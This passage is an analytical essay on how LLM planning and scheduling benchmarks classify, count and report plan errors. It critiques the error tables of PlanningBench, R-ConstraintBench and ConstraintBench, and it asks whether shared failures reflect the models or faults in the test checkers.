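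Limits on reply length vary widely, from 2,048 tokens for Qwen 2.5-72B in the renaming test to the 128,000 that *LexiCon* allowed GPT-5. Qwen's limit would be too short to write out a plan of a thousand steps, however well the model could plan.

GPT-5.4 may also have done poorly on PlanBench because it ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Its scores of 7% to 49% probably understate what it can do, since GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% on the same four tasks. Grading errors could also have contributed to the low scores.

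Whether a model may use tools can change its score even more. La Malfa and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-5.4 translated each problem into PDDL, a solver searched for the plan, and the model revised the translation if something went wrong. The score rose to 90% on one PlanBench task and 100% on the other three. This result is useful to someone who wants a working plan, but it mainly measures how well the model translates, because the solver does the planning. Tools can also lower a score. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of a set of hard Sokoban puzzles on its own but 20% with the solver, probably because of translation errors.

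## How are plan errors classified and counted?

An error table is meant to supplement the pass rate by showing how plans failed. Testers classify the errors in two ways. A checker can record which rule a plan broke, such as the required order of two tasks, or a person or another language model can judge why the plan went wrong, for example because the model overlooked a rule or made an arithmetic mistake. In both cases, the tester's counting method affects the percentages and can change which kind of error looks most common.

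### Labels for the broken rule

A checker that tests each hard constraint separately can label an error without further judgment. In schedules, the usual labels are precedence violations, double-booking and missed time windows (release times and deadlines). In classical plans, they are unmet preconditions and goals not reached. Some problems need more checks. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) also checks whether each robot has the required skills, whether its load is within the limit and whether its battery would run out, and it suggests a repair for each error, such as swapping two steps.

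Papers don't always use the same error categories. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) counts machine-overlap errors and resource-capacity errors separately, although both are forms of double-booking. A machine that does one job at a time is a resource with a capacity of one, so double-booking the van in the four-task example could count as either error.

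The main advantage of rule labels is that anyone with the plan and the constraints will assign the same labels. But they don't show the cause of an error. For example, Plan P starts B at hour 2, although A ends at hour 3. The model may have failed to account for B's dependence on A, or it may have accounted for it but used a duration of two hours for A. The checker reports the same violation in both cases.

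### Labels for the supposed cause

Cause labels need written definitions because readers can interpret the same mistake differently. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), which deals with plans for looking up information, defines one label for plans that drop, change or misapply a time constraint, such as a plan that ignores "as of May 2023" in the question. Another covers plans whose steps are in the wrong order.

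*PlanningBench*, from May 2026, labels planning errors by cause. Its 467 test problems come from more than 30 kinds of task, such as nurse rosters, exam timetables and delivery routes. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, checks each answer against a list of requirements, and the answer passes if it meets them all. GPT-5.4 passed most often, on 63.2% of the problems, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro on 53.3%. Three small Qwen3 models passed on less than 1%.

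Each failed plan is then assigned one primary error type. The table breaks down the failures of four of the models by type, with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Error type | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or assignment | 65.5% | 60.9% | 73.2% | 83.5% |
| Constraint omitted | 15.1% | 19.9% | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Lost track of the state | 11.3% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
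| Missing explanation | 4.6% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Wrong format | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Wrong calculation or assignment is the most common error type for all eleven models in the analysis, at 61% to 84% of failures. The category covers numerical, timing, scheduling, allocation and logical errors, which are most of what can go wrong in a plan, so the label gives limited information about why a plan failed. Plans P and Q would probably both get this label, although only P breaks the required order.

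The error analysis doesn't identify who or what assigned the labels, and it reports no test of whether a second reader would agree. Such a test would be useful because the categories overlap. The error in Plan P could be labelled a wrong calculation, an omitted constraint or a loss of state, depending on what the reader thinks the model was doing. A high agreement figure would also need a correction for chance, because two readers who picked labels at random in the proportions of the Qwen3-32B column would agree 71% of the time.

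In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested plans that chain software tools together, using a language model to check each plan for six types of error. To choose that model, they compared labels from five models with their own hand labels on 720 samples. Gemini 3 Pro's labels matched theirs most often, at 92%, so they used it for the main results.

Some schemes mix the rules that plans break with the causes of the errors. *ConstraintBench* (2026) counts broken constraints and then sorts them into four groups, one of which it calls "constraint-specific reasoning failures". This group includes missed delivery windows, the most common violation in its vehicle-routing problems, with 29 cases. The checker can detect that a delivery missed its window, but it can't determine whether the cause was bad reasoning or something else, such as misreading the window.

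Program checks can also identify the stage at which an agent failed. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark now called SOPBench, gave agents 663 service requests in settings such as a bank and a library. Before booking a driving test, the agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. A program checks whether the agent made the required verifications in the right order, correctly judged whether the action was allowed, and left the database in the right state. An agent that books the test without verifying the user's age fails the first check even if the user is 30. Verification errors were the most common among the models of 2024 and early 2025, followed by wrong judgments about whether the action was allowed, then database errors.

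*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) classifies failures on SOPBench differently, with 79% procedural, 14% related to system state and 8% related to tool use. "Procedural" could cover both skipped verifications and wrong judgments, so the two sets of results can't show whether newer models fail differently from older ones, even though both come from the same benchmark.

### One label per plan or several

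A failed plan often contains more than one error. *PlanningBench* prints an example in which a factory must make six orders on one production line over three days. Each day has two shifts, and each shift has time for 12 batches. The plan should leave as few batches as possible unfinished at their due dates and, after that, spread the work evenly over the shifts. The model's plan leaves one batch unfinished. The analysis lists four errors:

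- One batch of the last order is late.
- The first shift has 12 batches, where the reference plan has 11.
- The third day uses 177 kg of raw material, but only 174 kg arrives that day.
- The busiest and quietest shifts differ by two batches, when a difference of one is possible.

These four errors come from two decisions. The model scheduled one batch fewer than would fit on the second night and moved that batch to the third day, where it displaced a batch of the last order and raised the material use from 174 to 177 kg. The model also split the first day's work 12 to 10 instead of 11 to 11, which caused the other two errors.

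The material shortage may not be an error. The plan used only 185 of the 194 kg that arrived for the second day, and nothing in the problem forbids using the other 9 kg a day later. If that is allowed, the plan seems to break no hard constraint and fails only because a better plan exists. Depending on the counting method, this plan contains four errors, two or none. In the published table, it would count as one failure with one label.

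Giving each failed plan only one error label leaves out more errors for weak models than for strong ones. Based on the published averages, GPT-5.4's failed plans met about 79% of their checklist items, while Qwen3-32B's met about 30%. Only a small share of Qwen3-32B's failed plans were labeled as omitting a constraint, but many others may also have omitted one and been labeled as having a wrong calculation instead.

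Sun and colleagues allow several error labels per plan and instruct the judge not to stop after finding one error. When models had to write a complete plan in advance, GPT-5 failed on 25.5% of the tasks. Its six error rates add up to 32.0%, or about 1.3 labels per failed plan. InternVL3.5-30B, a small open model, averaged about 2.1 labels per failed plan.

The difference can be much larger. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which tests agents on chores involving calendars, notes and email, also allows several labels per run. Failures to update a tool correctly appeared in 95.4% of the failed runs and format errors in 75.0%. The seven categories it lists add up to 445%, or about four and a half labels per failed run. If each run had received only one label, with priority given to tool failures, at most 4.6% could have counted as format errors. The low share of format errors in *PlanningBench*, at most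 3.4%, may partly reflect a similar labeling rule.

### Plans or violations

Starting B an hour early in plan P breaks two constraints, the required order and the limit of one van. Counting both violations counts the same early start twice, because any plan for this instance that double-books the van also breaks the required order. A and B are the only tasks that use the van, and the required order already forbids them to overlap.

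The count of two also leaves out a problem. Both violations concern B, and moving B to hour 3 repairs them but creates a new violation at D. The distance to validity is therefore two start times, which equals the number of original violations only by coincidence.

Plan Q's only violation is that it double-books the technician between hours 5 and 6. No precedence rule connects C and D, so this is only a resource error. The table shows what a tester would report for the two plans together.

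| Way of counting | Plan P | Plan Q | Precedence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every violation | 1 precedence, 1 double-booking | 1 double-booking | 1 of 3 |
| One per plan, precedence rules first | 1 precedence | 1 double-booking | 1 of 2 |
| One per plan, resource rules first | 1 double-booking | 1 double-booking | 0 of 2 |

The same two plans can thus suggest that the model gets the order wrong in half of its errors or in none of them.

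With larger capacities, it isn't obvious what counts as one double-booking. *A Two-Stage Optimization Framework for Real-World Large-Scale University Course Timetabling* (2026) gives the example of 108 courses that need a certain type of room at the same time, when only 100 are available. A checker could count this as one overloaded hour, eight courses too many or 5,778 pairs of overlapping courses. No particular pair causes the overload, so the method records one overload of eight and lists all the courses that contribute to it.

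### Stopping at the first error

Some checkers stop at the first error. This is enough to decide whether a plan passes, but it makes the error table depend on the order of the checks, as in the last two rows above. For classical plans, the checks follow the order of the actions. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) simulated Blocksworld plans until an action broke a rule and recorded how far each plan had got. For the weaker models, more than half of the plans failed at the first action, so the simulation never tested the later actions in those plans.

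A checker that continues after an error also needs a rule for what state the world is in. In an example from Armony and colleagues, block *b* is on block *c*, and block *a* is on the table. A model's eight-step plan starts by lifting *a* off *c*, which is impossible. A checker that stops there finds one error. A checker that skips every impossible action and leaves the state unchanged finds eight, because each later step also depends on something that hasn't happened. The second step, for example, puts down *a*, which the hand never picked up. A checker that carries on as though each action had worked finds two errors, the first step and the seventh, which picks up *b* from the table although *b* is still on *c*.

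A checker that stops early also undercounts missed goals, because it can test the goal only in plans that run to the end. Even these plans often miss the goal. In 34% of the combinations of model, prompt and other settings that Armony and colleagues tried, fewer than half of the plans that ran to the end reached the goal.

### Failures left out of the table

An error table usually covers only some of the failures. *PlanningBench* leaves out refusals and blank answers and doesn't report how many there were. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, where a model translates scheduling problems for a solver, every run has one of four outcomes: a feasible schedule, an infeasible schedule, no solution or a failed run. Only an infeasible schedule can have a precedence or resource error, so these error labels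 don't cover failed runs or runs that produce no solution.

Format errors made up about 77% of Gemma 3's failures on BANGLAPLAN, so a table that covered only readable plans would leave out more than three quarters of those failures.

Partly finished plans cause a similar problem. *SCHEDBench* (2026) calculates a violation rate by dividing the number of violations by the number of assignments in the reply. The rate can exceed 1, because one assignment can break several constraints. With four assignments each, plan P has a rate of 0.5 and plan Q has a rate of 0.25. A reply that schedules only task A, at hour 0, has a rate of zero, the same as a valid plan. *SCHEDBench* therefore also reports coverage, the share of the required assignments that the reply contains, which is 25% for this reply.

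### Shares of errors or rates

A share is a percentage of a model's errors, while a rate is a percentage of the plans or constraints in the test. Shares can make a strong model look weak, because they add up to 100% however few errors there are. In Sun and colleagues' results, broken constraints account for 51% of GPT-5's error labels and 26% of InternVL3.5-30B's. But GPT-5 broke a constraint in 16.4% of its plans, compared with 49.7% for InternVL3.5-30B.

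*PlanningBench* reports errors only as shares of each model's failures. It describes GPT-5.4 as having the highest rate of state-tracking errors, at 11.3%. Since GPT-5.4 failed on 36.8% of the problems, these errors affected about 4% of all its plans. If few answers were blank, that is a lower rate than for seven of the other ten models.

Each error type's share also depends on how many constraints of that type the test contains. The earlier schedule for 25 jobs on one machine has 300 pairs of jobs that must not overlap and 22 precedence constraints. If a model broke both types at the same rate, about 93% of its errors would be overlaps. A tester who saw only the shares might conclude that the model is especially prone to double-booking. Dividing the violations of each type by the number of constraints of that type avoids this mistake but doesn't remove double counting of the kind in plan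 P. In SOPBench, database errors may be the least common of the three main types partly because many actions don't change the database, as Li and colleagues point out.

### What an error table has to state

To interpret an error table, readers need to know whether each entry counts a plan, an action or a violation, how many labels a plan can get, and how the tester chose among them. They also need to know whether the checker stopped at the first error, how many failures the table leaves out, and how many constraints of each type the test problems contained. Labels that name the cause of an error require written definitions, a statement of who assigned them, and a measure of agreement with a second reader.

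The error analysis in *PlanningBench* defines its categories, states that each plan gets one label and names the kinds of reply it excludes. It doesn't explain how the labeler chose the primary error or report how many replies were excluded. For rule labels, a tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing the full list of broken constraints for every plan, so that readers can count them to suit their own question.

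## Do models mainly get the order wrong or double-book resources?

In an error table that Jain and Wetter published in August 2025, the mix of errors differed by model. When OpenAI's o3 wrote an invalid schedule, the error was nearly always a task that started before one it depended on. For Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost half the errors were pairs of tasks that ran at the same time although the rules forbade it. Jain and Wetter conclude that models have specific weaknesses, but their numbers support this only weakly, mainly because the models failed on different kinds of problem.

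### 200 levels of difficulty

*R-ConstraintBench* sorts the tasks of each instance into layers and adds precedence constraints one at a time. Each constraint runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so no task can end up waiting for itself. An instance's level is its number of precedence constraints, from 1 to 200, and there are ten instances at each level. Four sets of 2,000 instances, with two to five layers, contain only precedence constraints, and a simple program can solve them quickly.

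Two more sets of 2,000 add resource downtime, release times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap, each with a probability of 75%. One set is abstract, with names such as Task_7 and Resource_2. The other is about moving server racks between two data centers. Each rack goes through five steps (shutdown, unracking, transport, installation and testing), and all the racks share one forklift and one convoy.

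The generator skips any precedence constraint that the existing ones already imply. But a constraint added later can make an earlier one redundant. In the abstract example Jain and Wetter give, 8 of the 26 precedence constraints follow from the others. The level therefore overstates how many precedence constraints add a restriction to the plan.

The test covered nine models, all from 2024 or 2025. Each got one prompt per instance, used no tools and had to return the whole schedule at once. In the results, "o3" means o3-pro.

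### From 0.931 to 0.214

The main score is a weighted average of the share of instances solved at each level, $F(k)$, with more weight on the higher levels:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{200} w_k F(k), \qquad w_k = \frac{2k}{200 \times 201}$$

The upper half of the levels accounts for three quarters of the score, so a model that solved everything up to level 100 and nothing after would score 0.25. The number in parentheses in the table is the breakpoint, the first level at which a model solves fewer than 70% of the instances.

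| Model | Precedence only, five layers | All rules, abstract | All rules, data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 (>200) | 0.924 (>200) | 0.661 (95) |
| o3 | 0.886 (>200) | 0.931 (>200) | 0.214 (49) |
| Grok 4 | 0.982 (>200) | 0.183 (40) | 0.483 (61) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 (199) | 0.289 (50) | 0.282 (50) |
| o4-mini | 0.608 (100) | 0.259 (25) | 0.028 (16) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.333 (39) | 0.028 (6) | 0.010 (1) |
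| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.064 (41) | 0.017 (12) | 0.023 (13) |
| Qwen3 | 0.041 (22) | 0.003 (6) | 0.006 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 0.014 (18) | 0.006 (1) | 0.000 (1) |

The best models were nearly perfect when precedence was the only rule. Adding the other rules hardly affected GPT-5 and o3 on the abstract problems, but Grok 4 dropped from 0.982 to 0.183. o3 fell from 0.931 on those problems to 0.214 on the data-center problems, while Grok 4's score rose. The benchmark's overall score averages the last two columns, which puts GPT-5 first with 0.792 and o3 second with 0.572.

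The data-center problems can be tricky even at the lowest level. The printed example has only two racks, and a deadline at minute 52 means Rack 2 must get the forklift first. The convoy is available from minute 88 to minute 169, and both racks are ready for it by minute 88. Rack 1's trip takes 33 minutes and Rack 2's takes 58, so only one trip fits in that window. If Rack 1 takes the convoy first, Rack 2 has to wait until minute 203, and its installation ends at minute 302, two minutes after the deadline. A valid plan is possible, but only if Rack 2 takes the convoy first.

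The same bad decision can appear as three different errors, depending on the rest of the plan. Suppose a plan sends Rack 1 first. If everything else is scheduled correctly, the checker reports a missed deadline. If the plan meets the deadline by starting to install Rack 2 at minute 259, before the rack arrives, the error is a precedence violation. If the plan sends the convoy straight back out at minute 121, the error is that the trip overlaps the downtime.

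Jain and Wetter attribute the drop in scores to the interaction between constraints. Grok 4's results show that the extra rules matter, but the benchmark adds all the extra kinds of rule at once, so it can't separate the effect of their interaction from the effect of any one kind or of simply having more constraints.

### How fragile is the breakpoint?

With ten instances per level, a model reaches its breakpoint the first time it solves six or fewer. Suppose a model solves every instance with probability 0.9, whatever the level. The chance that it solves six or fewer at a given level is small:

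$$P(X \le 6) = \sum_{x=0}^{6} \binom{10}{x}\, 0.9^x\, 0.1^{10-x} \approx 0.0128$$

But it has 200 opportunities to do so, and the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0128)^{200} \approx 0.92$$

This model's breakpoint would be at level 54 or lower in half of all tests, even though the model is no worse at level 200 than at level 1. A model with a 95% success rate would have only a 19% chance of getting a breakpoint. A five-point difference in success rate could therefore make one model appear to break down early and the other appear never to break down.

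The published breakpoints are steadier than this calculation predicts. On the five-layer precedence problems, o3 scored 0.886. A model with that success rate at every level would have about a 98% chance of dropping below 70% at some level, yet o3's breakpoint is above 200. Jain and Wetter plot their results as moving averages over ten levels and may have read the breakpoints off those curves, although their definition doesn't mention smoothing. If so, each point would average about 100 attempts, and a model with a 90% success rate would almost never fall below the threshold. Smoothed breakpoints would be more trustworthy, but readers couldn't reproduce them from the published definition.

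### The error table

The checker sorts violations into four types. A fifth category, "other", covers unreadable replies and some combinations of small errors.

| Model | Precedence | Forbidden overlap | Resource or downtime | Release time or deadline | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.7% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.7% | 18.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
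| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 | 56.8% | 19.7% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 45.4% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.8% | 17.5% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.6% | 23.2% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Grok 4 | 38.5% | 48.4% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Jain and Wetter read these profiles as weaknesses in particular kinds of reasoning and advise users to choose a model that is strong on the constraints they deal with most. Both work for Labelbox, which supplies training data. Labelbox's *Announcing R-ConstraintBench* (2025) describes the failures as "diagnostic" and recommends building training data around them, which the company offers to help with.

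A high precedence share doesn't mean that a model is bad at putting tasks in order. GPT-5 and o3 have two of the highest precedence shares in the table, but they solved 97.9% and 95.2% of the 8,000 problems that contain only precedence constraints. GPT-4o has a lower share than either, but it solved only 8.8% of those problems.

### Forbidden overlaps and double-booking

In the data-center example, any plan that breaks the overlap rule also double-books the forklift. The prompt lists five pairs of tasks that can't run at the same time, and both tasks in each pair need the only forklift.

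The abstract problems are different because they can forbid two tasks from overlapping even when the tasks don't compete for a resource. The printed example has 12 tasks and forbids 49 of the 66 possible pairs from overlapping. This is close to 75%, so the generator probably bans each pair at random with that probability. Only 2 of the 49 banned pairs compete for a resource that can serve just one task at a time. The other 47 bans are arbitrary, so breaking one doesn't double-book anything.

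Forbidden overlaps make up 48.4% of Grok 4's errors, while resource or downtime violations make up only 8.7%. If most of the overlaps had come from the data-center plans, resource errors should be about as common, because each overlap there would also exceed the forklift's capacity. Most of the overlaps therefore probably came from the abstract problems, unless the table drops the resource label when both apply. Either way, the 48.4% doesn't show that Grok 4 tends to double-book resources.

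Precedence errors and forbidden overlaps also aren't independent. In the same abstract example, 18 of the 26 precedence constraints connect tasks that are also forbidden to overlap, so starting the later task slightly too early breaks two rules. If a plan gets the whole order right, 28 of the 49 forbidden overlaps can't happen, but the model still has to avoid the other 21 separately.

### How the number of constraints shapes the profile

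Most of a model's errors can be of one kind just because that kind of constraint is more common, as in the earlier example of 25 jobs on one machine. If a problem has 150 precedence constraints and 20 forbidden overlaps, and a model violates both at the same rate, 88% of its errors would be precedence errors.

The two sets have different mixes of constraints. The abstract example has 26 precedence constraints and 49 forbidden overlaps, so if a model broke both kinds at the same rate, 35% of its violations would be precedence errors. The data-center example has 9 precedence constraints and 5 forbidden overlaps, so the share would be 64%. The same model could therefore look prone to overlaps on one set and to ordering mistakes on the other.

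The models' failures also came from different sets. Assuming o3 did no better on the harder abstract problems than on the easier ones, at least 90% of its failures on the two mixed sets were on data-center problems, compared with at least 75% for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored much lower on the abstract problems than on the data-center ones, so it probably failed more often on those. This fits the error table, in which o3 and GPT-5 mostly break precedence constraints and Grok 4 has the largest share of overlaps. But o4-mini doesn't fit the pattern, since it failed often on both sets and 70.7% of its errors were still precedence violations.

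Stronger models also fail at higher levels, where there are more precedence constraints to break. This could help explain GPT-5's profile, because its data-center breakpoint is the highest of the nine. It doesn't explain o3's profile well, because o3 reached its breakpoint on those problems earlier than Grok 4 did. We also can't tell how far the balance shifts as the level rises, because the number of forbidden overlaps grows with the number of tasks, and Jain and Wetter don't report either number by level.

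The number of constraints of each type can't fully explain o3's mix of errors. The model made about 94 precedence errors for every forbidden overlap. If it broke both types of constraint at the same rate, the problems would need to contain about 94 precedence constraints for every constraint against overlap, which is implausible. Something about the data-center problems probably led o3 to break the required order, but this tendency appears mainly on those problems, so it is much narrower than a general weakness with precedence.

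### What do the percentages count?

Jain and Wetter say that they classified "every invalid schedule", which could include the failures on the precedence-only problems. Including those failures would inflate the precedence shares, because precedence is the only rule a schedule can break on those problems.

Either the table leaves out the precedence-only problems, or a plan can contribute several labels. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 5,328 of the 8,000 precedence-only instances and 3,852 of the 4,000 mixed ones, so 58% of its failures came from the precedence-only sets. If the table covered all failures and gave each plan one label, "precedence" and "other" would make up at least 58% of its errors, because precedence-only failures can only fall into those two categories. They make up only 53.7%. For Qwen3, 64.8% of failures came from the precedence-only sets, but the two categories make up only 62.2%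 of errors.

The checker can assign more than one error type to a plan, so the percentages may count some plans more than once. If so, they are shares of all error labels rather than of plans, since each row adds up to 100%. In that case, o3's precedence share of 93.7% wouldn't mean that 93.7% of its invalid plans had a precedence error.

Leaving out the precedence-only problems would change little for the strongest models. With one label per plan, o3's precedence share would fall from 93.7% to about 92% and GPT-5's from 68.4% to about 60%.

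Jain and Wetter print a failed plan with the checker's output, and the example shows how much an error count depends on what is counted as one error. The plan schedules eight tasks and satisfies all ten precedence constraints, but it breaks four of the 21 bans on overlaps. Four of the output's eight entries are for these overlaps, and the other four are for a single clash over Resource_1, listed once for each time step from 14 to 17.

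Even that clash is doubtful, because one of the two tasks involved, Task_6, doesn't need Resource_1 according to the prompt. The model listed the resource anyway, and the checker seems to have used the model's list. Resource errors therefore make up half of the entries or one fifth of the separate clashes, but none of the errors if the prompt determines which resources a task needs. If the checker always uses the model's list, it could also miss a real double-booking when a model omits a resource.

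### Newer results

Studies from 2026 cover newer models but don't settle the question either. *ConstraintBench* tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 project-planning problems each. Only 8.3% of the plans were valid. The checker found 1,412 violations, about 13 per invalid plan. Most often, the models gave a task less time than it required. Ordering errors and double-booking were less common.

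The same models did much better on job-shop problems, where each job is a fixed sequence of steps and each machine handles one step at a time. On average, 76.7% of these plans were valid. Both ordering mistakes and double-bookings are possible in job-shop plans, but the published error analysis has no separate breakdown for them. Their violations must be among the 145 of the benchmark's 4,314 that fit none of the analysis's four error groups.

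*SCHEDBench* doesn't report violations by type, but its scores offer indirect evidence. GPT-5.5 wrote valid plans for 98.1% of 262 job-shop problems and 22.0% of 400 project problems. Both kinds have precedence constraints, and the main difference is that several tasks in a project can share a resource at once as long as their total demand stays within its capacity. Adding up demand may therefore be harder for the model than keeping two jobs off the same machine, but much of the gap depends on the prompt's wording, since GPT-5.5 solved 82% of a sample of 100 project problems when they were worded more plainly.

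A model can also avoid double-booking by running only one task at a time. Qwen3.5-27B may have done something like this in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, which doesn't report totals for each type of error. When the model wrote job-shop schedules itself, 52% were valid, but the median valid schedule took about eight times as long as the best known one. The same approach would work for the project problems, which have no deadlines, yet only 4% of Qwen's plans were valid for the single-mode version, where each task has one fixed duration. Differences between problem types may therefore reflect the model's strategy as well as the difficulty of the constraints.

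*PlanningBench* can't answer this question because its main error category covers both scheduling and allocation. *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use software tools under constraints, is more useful because it reports how often models violate each category of constraint. Models most often violated constraints on resources and on the content of the reply. But in most of the resource errors, the model made more tool calls than the limit allowed, which is different from double-booking. None of these studies gives separate violation rates for precedence and double-booking in schedules.

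## When many models make the same error, is the model or the test at fault?

In *ConstraintBench*, all six models gave tasks too little time on nearly every project-planning problem. Language models learn from similar text, so they may share a weakness. But a fault in the test would also affect every model, for example if the checker enforced a rule that the prompt didn't state. A shared error therefore can't show by itself whether the models or the test is at fault.

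### 200 tasks in ten domains

A team at the company Haladir published *ConstraintBench* in February 2026. It has 20 tasks in each of ten domains, from vehicle routing to investment portfolios. A language model wrote a business scenario for each task, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the best plan and proved that no better one exists. The model under test reads the scenario, which is written in ordinary words, and has one attempt to produce a plan in a fixed format without using a solver. A separate program checks every constraint. A plan counts as optimal if it is valid and its cost, profit or duration is within 0.1% of the solver's.

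| Model | Valid | Valid and optimal | No readable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% | 1 of 200 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% | 5 |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.5% | 8.5% | 0 |

The intervals are about ±7 points, so these scores don't show which of the first two models is better. The valid plans averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value. The Haladir team concludes that the models have more trouble obeying the constraints than finding the best plan.

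Some of the failures come from a length limit. In 18 of the 22 cases without a readable plan, the model used up its tokens on reasoning before it wrote the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 13 of the 22 cases. Of its 187 readable plans, 52% were valid.

The share of valid plans varied far more between domains than between models. On average, 85.0% of plans were valid for facility location (choosing which warehouses or service centers to open) and 83.3% for production mix (choosing how much of each product to make). Only 8.3% were valid for project planning and 0.8% for crew assignment, where the six models produced one valid plan in 120 attempts.

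### What 4,314 violations count

The checker found 4,314 violations, and the Haladir team sorted most of them into four groups. The table compares each group's share of the violations with its share of the 553 invalid plans. The total of 553 follows from the published validity rates and includes the unreadable replies.

| Group | Domains | Violations | Invalid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural misunderstanding | project planning, crew assignment | 2,758 (64%) | 229 (41%) |
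| Invented names | bin packing | 691 (16%) | 88 (16%) |
| Failures on specific constraints | vehicle routing, portfolios, shift scheduling | 615 (14%) | 145 (26%) |
| Budgets and capacities exceeded | facility location, order fulfillment | 105 (2%) | 43 (8%) |
| In no group | job shop, production mix | 145 (3%) | 48 (9%) |

Project planning and crew assignment account for almost two thirds of the violations but only two fifths of the invalid plans. A failed project plan contains about 13 violations on average, while a failed order-fulfillment plan contains about one. If a model misreads how long tasks last, the checker can report the same misreading once for every task in the project. A reader who sees only the violation counts could conclude that misunderstood structure is by far the biggest problem, but the failed plans are more evenly distributed.

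The groups also follow domain boundaries. All 1,346 violations in crew assignment count as structural misunderstanding, although they span 38 types, including tasks with too few hours of work and workers with uneven loads. The group names are therefore an interpretation of what went wrong in each domain, and the checker's output doesn't establish them.

### Does the last period count?

Most violations in project planning had the message "duration too short". The Haladir team calls this "a systematic misparse of how duration constraints work", meaning that the models misunderstood the problem. A simpler possible explanation is that the models and the checker counted time differently.

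The project-planning tasks ask for the period in which each task starts and the period in which it finishes. Suppose the periods are hours numbered from 1, and a model writes the valid plan for the van example like this:

| Task | Duration | Start | Finish | Finish minus start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Task A occupies hours 1, 2 and 3, so it gets the three hours it needs. People count this way when they say that a three-day course starting on Monday finishes on Wednesday. But a checker that calculates duration as finish minus start gets two hours for A. Every other task also comes out an hour short, so the checker reports four violations in a valid plan. It reports no ordering errors, because B still starts after A's finish.

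That pattern resembles the published results, where "duration too short" dominates and ordering errors are less common. An average of 13 violations per failed plan would also fit if each project has about 13 tasks, but the published description doesn't give the number of tasks.

The job-shop results support the same conclusion. Those problems require only start times and machines, so a model can't report a wrong finish time. If the models underestimated how long work takes, they would also start the next step too early in these problems, but 76.7% of their job-shop plans were valid.

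Ten of the 120 project plans were valid, five of them from GPT-5.2, which also suggests that the prompt doesn't make the task impossible. Three of the ten were optimal, so they can't have passed just because the model left spare time everywhere. In at least some cases, a model counted the way the checker does. The prompt may be unclear and the model happened to pick the right reading, or the prompt may state the rule and the models usually didn't follow it, in which case the models are at fault.

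The prompts and the checker's code would settle the question. The Haladir team promised to release both, but they don't appear to be public, and the only published prompt is a shortened one for facility location. So a difference in counting is only an inference, but it explains the direction and number of the errors and the job-shop scores better than a general inability to handle durations does. It is unlikely to explain the crew assignment errors, because no single convention would produce 38 types of violation.

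### Bins that do not exist

In bin packing, a model has to assign items to containers. Most of the violations were references to containers that the checker didn't recognize, which produced errors such as "Unknown bin: b2-1". The Haladir team calls this hallucination, the usual term for a language model making something up.

The name "b2-1" probably comes from a real label, *b2*, in the bin-packing prompt, since the facility-location prompt uses similar short labels, such as *c1* for a customer and *f1* for a facility. If the problem offers several bins of type *b2*, a model needs a name for each copy, and *b2-1* is a natural choice for the first, but the checker may require a different name. This is also an inference, and the prompt may well list the permitted names. GPT-5.2-pro wrote valid plans for 70% of these tasks, GPT-5.2 for 50%, and the other four models for 5% to 20%, so a model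 can find names that the checker accepts.

Vehicle routing has an even odder split. OpenAI's three models wrote valid routes for 65% to 80% of the tasks, while the three from Anthropic and Google each managed exactly 10%. The small o4-mini scored 75%, far above Claude Opus 4.6, although it did worse than Opus in most other domains. The Haladir team used different settings to get structured answers from each company's models, and a difference in how those settings handle routes could produce such a gap. OpenAI's models could also be better at routing. The 29 missed delivery windows look like real planning errors, but they can't explain all the failures, because the Anthropic and Google models alone failed 54 routing tasks.

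A fault in these domains would affect both the models' scores and the gap between them. Without project planning, crew assignment, bin packing and vehicle routing, GPT-5.2-pro's score would rise from 65% to 85% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 49% to 77%. The gap would fall from 16 points to 8.

### A reference plan that may break the rules

Facility location had the most valid plans, 102 of 120, but none was optimal. The closest was 0.8% from the solver's value, and the median was 9.4% away. The Haladir team attributes this to rules of thumb, such as opening cheap facilities and assigning customers to nearby ones, which give good but not optimal plans.

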